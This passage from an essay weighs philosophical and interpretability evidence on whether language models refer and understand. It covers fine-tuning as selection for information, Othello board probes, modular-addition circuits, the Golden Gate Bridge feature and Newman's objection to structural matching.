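They argue that language models meet the condition about information because people who live in the world write the text. This connection to the world is indirect, as is most people's connection to quarks and ancient cities. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a related argument by Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it because they belong to a community with a history of using the name, and a model trained on that community's text may be able to refer to it in much the same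 way.

The condition about selection is harder to meet. Suppose many writers wrongly call Sydney the capital of Australia. The most useful internal state for predicting their text tracks what writers say. If developers then train the model to answer accurately, a state that leads to "Canberra" becomes more useful, because Canberra is the capital. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rest their main argument on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot. When fine-tuning rewards true answers, it selects states for the information they carry about the world.

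The argument is weaker where human raters supply the reward, since some of them may also believe that Sydney is the capital, and training would then select for what raters believe. It also applies best to models trained with rewards, whereas the clearest evidence that next-token prediction produces human-like categories comes from base models. For base models, Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that prediction may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in restricted domains such as board games.

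Coelho Mollo and Millière's account doesn't require a model to see or have a body. A model that takes in images may still represent only patterns of pixels if its training never selected for anything more. The account doesn't require human-like concepts either. A model's states could refer to features of the world that help it predict text but that people have no word for. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that some of the content may be partly or wholly alien.

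Cojocariu objects in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* (2026) that language can produce only concepts about grounding, never grounding itself, so any further set of conditions would just be another description. But a description of a process, such as digestion, can correctly state what the process requires without carrying it out. The objection does show that the argument depends on whether these theories of representation are right.

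In a comment on the post, a reader objects that engineers also tune the controllers in industrial machines so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. If selection for useful information is enough for reference, a state inside a controller might refer to the temperature of a furnace. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they say that having states with content doesn't entail having a mind or understanding language. But reference would then require so little that a system could have it without understanding anything.

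### Three tiers of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They then look for mechanisms inside models that make such connections, and sort these mechanisms into three tiers.

| Tier | What the model connects | Main example |
|---|---|---|
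| Conceptual understanding | different descriptions of the same thing | a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State-of-the-world understanding | things and the facts about them | a representation of an Othello board |
| Principled understanding | many facts that follow from one rule | a circuit that adds numbers on a circle |

Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chatbot model. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and its strongest responses were specific to that bridge. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about the model's physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature unifies different descriptions and also affects what the model produces.

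Claude 3 Sonnet's training included images and went beyond next-token prediction, so the feature can't be attributed to prediction alone. Setting the feature to ten times its maximum activation shows that it can control the output, but not that the model relies on it to answer ordinary questions about bridges.

For facts about the world, Beckmann and Queloz use the example of Marie Curie and physics. A model's layers contain weights that can add facts about a person to the vector for that person, and interventions have confirmed that much of this recall happens in those weights. But Beckmann and Queloz's most detailed example is a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello.

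Researchers trained the model on lists of Othello moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", without giving it the board or the rules. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square. The model still predicted legal moves, even in games with openings left out of its training. The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square from the model's vectors. Linear probes did poorly at classifying discs as black or white, but were almost perfect at classifying them as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent). When researchers edited the vector to flip a disc, the model predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board.

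This bears on the octopus thought experiment. The model learned only from the names of moves, yet it came to track the board, which the names don't describe. Form can therefore carry enough information to reconstruct the situation that produced it. But in Othello the moves and the rules determine the board exactly, whereas no fixed rule leads from a sentence to what a speaker had in mind. Beckmann and Queloz also warn against generalising from such a small, closed world. Even in Othello, the model seemed to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts were good enough.

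The evidence for principled understanding comes from a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The model soon got all its training examples right but failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. The training penalised large weights, which favoured a compact rule over a memorised table.

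Researchers worked out the rule from the model's weights. The model represents each number as an angle on a circle, adds two numbers by adding their angles, and scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but on a single circle its neighbours score almost as high. The model therefore combines several circles, and the step from one number to the next covers a different angle on each. The next table shows this for 55 + 71 with two circles, one of which turns 20 times as far per step as the other.

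| Possible answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

The slow circle barely separates 13 from 12, and the fast one barely separates 13 from 30, but only 13 scores highly on both. The actual model used five circles.

In this example, a network clearly replaced memorised facts with the rule that connects them, but the example is also the furthest from everyday concepts. The network only did addition, which has an exact rule, whereas people disagree about whether a concept like furniture includes bookends.

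Large models also seem to use such mechanisms alongside cruder ones. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the last digits. In tests of logic, researchers found a circuit that follows the form of an argument. Other mechanisms respond to the argument's content and can overwhelm this circuit, so a model may reject a valid argument because its premises are implausible. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms without central control. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether a model understood the question or used a shortcut.

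Their conclusion depends on the idea they started from. Bender and Koller could accept all of these mechanisms and still say that a system that connects descriptions of a bridge has connected only forms. The mechanisms are evidence of whether a model has unified what it has learned, but not of whether such unity is enough for understanding.

### Newman's objection

Beckmann and Queloz also find that the directions for neighbouring squares in the Othello model lie near each other, so the directions roughly reproduce the grid. They take this match in structure as further evidence that the model represents the board. This kind of argument faces an objection that is almost a century old.

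In 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that perception gives us knowledge only of the physical world's structure, meaning how its parts relate to one another and not what they are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that we would then know almost nothing, because any collection of things with enough members can have any structure.

In one hierarchy, a robin is a bird, a trout is a fish, and birds and fish are animals. Five household objects have the same structure as these five concepts if we say that a spoon is "under" a kettle, a comb is "under" a key, and the kettle and the key are both "under" a shoe. The relation "under" is just a list of pairs, and someone can write such a list for any structure.

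The claim that some relation among a model's vectors has the structure of human concepts is nearly trivial, because it would also be true of an untrained model with enough vectors.

Researchers who compare models with people usually claim more than this. They choose a relation, such as cosine similarity, beforehand and match the model's vector for "robin" with people's judgements about robins. Four items form six pairs, which can be ranked by similarity in 720 ways, so a random ranking would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching the human one exactly. With hundreds of items, even a moderate correlation is very unlikely to arise by chance.

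The objection regains some force whenever researchers have more freedom, for example to fit weights that predict brain activity or to train a probe to find a board. In the Othello research, a similar analysis of random transformations of the moves also produced some of the board's layout, though much less clearly. The shuffled words in the tests of hierarchy and the nonsense answers in the "daxable" experiments matter because they show how good a match the method can produce when there is nothing meaningful to find.

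Choosing the relation beforehand still doesn't determine what the structure represents. In the seven-word hierarchy used earlier, swapping the plant and animal branches changes none of the distances, and neither does swapping flower with tree or bird with fish. The seven words can be assigned to the seven positions in eight ways without changing any distance. A learner who knew only the distances couldn't tell which branch contained the plants.

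A little contact with the world would help the learner a great deal. If someone showed it which position belonged to "flower", only two of the eight assignments would remain, because bird and fish could still change places. Showing it "bird" as well would leave one. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study by Patel and Pavlick in which language models given a few such examples could align their own structure with the real one. So the octopus, which can't identify a coconut, may need to see only a few objects before its knowledge of the language helps it identify others.

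### Where the structure came from

The most direct reply to Newman is that training produced the similarities between a model's vectors from text, some of it written by people who had seen robins. Nobody chose those similarities afterwards to match human judgements, the way I could list any pairs of household objects I liked. The gravity analogy also depends on how the relations arose.

The relations also apply to new cases. The list for the spoon and the kettle doesn't determine where a fork belongs. But a base model's vectors matched people's odd-one-out choices well above chance, although nobody had fitted them to those choices, and they helped to predict brain responses to new objects. We would have no reason to expect either result from a relation made up to fit the existing data.

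Anyone who replies this way concedes part of Newman's point, because the reply relies on more than structure. The causal history connects the vectors to the world, and the new predictions show that the match isn't an accident. A defender of conceptual role can add causes to the theory, but then has to give up the claim that relations between internal states are enough on their own.

The causal history also runs through what people choose to write, so the vectors may track robins, or they may track how people write about robins. These two possibilities usually lead to the same predictions, which differ only where people's writing leaves something out or gets it wrong. Colour may be an example. The base model did worst on colour in the odd-one-out task, as one would expect if the vectors follow what people write, although the definitions in the prompts may also have left colour out.

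### Findings that each view has to explain

Word2vec is a problem for the view that human-like organisation is sufficient for understanding. Its groups matched human categories almost as well as those of modern decoders, yet its vectors do little more than summarise a table of word co-occurrence. If similar groups were enough, that table would understand what birds are, which few people would accept. Conceptual role theory can avoid this conclusion by requiring inference, which word2vec doesn't carry out, and Beckmann and Queloz can avoid it by requiring mechanisms that use the connections. Both replies imply that evidence about clusters and hierarchies is not, on its own, evidence of understanding.

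Findings that a model trained only on form tracks something beyond form are difficult for Bender and Koller. The Othello model is the clearest example. Another is a base model that orders animals by size much as people do, though its training text may state many of the sizes. Bender and Koller can reply that none of this amounts to knowing what a speaker wants to communicate. But they also predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test because it can't connect its words to the world. As such systems do better on text-based tests, that prediction depends more on tests that involve actual objects, which a text-only model can't take.

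Piantadosi and Hill's view has more trouble explaining inconsistent use. In the potemkin study, chatbots usually defined concepts correctly but often misapplied them, and in an earlier study the similarities between GPT-3's concepts changed from task to task. If a concept is its role, it is unclear which concept a model has when it defines slant rhyme in one way and uses it in another. Piantadosi and Hill allow that meaning comes in degrees, and point out that "water" had some meaning before people connected it to hydrogen and oxygen, and gained more afterwards. This explains missing knowledge reasonably well, but it doesn't readily cover contradictory knowledge. It also makes the view hard to test unless its defenders say in advance which inferences a concept requires, because otherwise any mismatch with people can count as a somewhat poorer role.

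The motley mix explains the inconsistency more easily, since different mechanisms may produce the definition and the example. But it could also explain almost any pattern of success and failure after the fact. To establish that it explains a misapplied concept, researchers would have to find the mechanism that produces the correct definition and the one that produces the mistake, then show that suppressing the second removes the mistake and leaves the definition intact.
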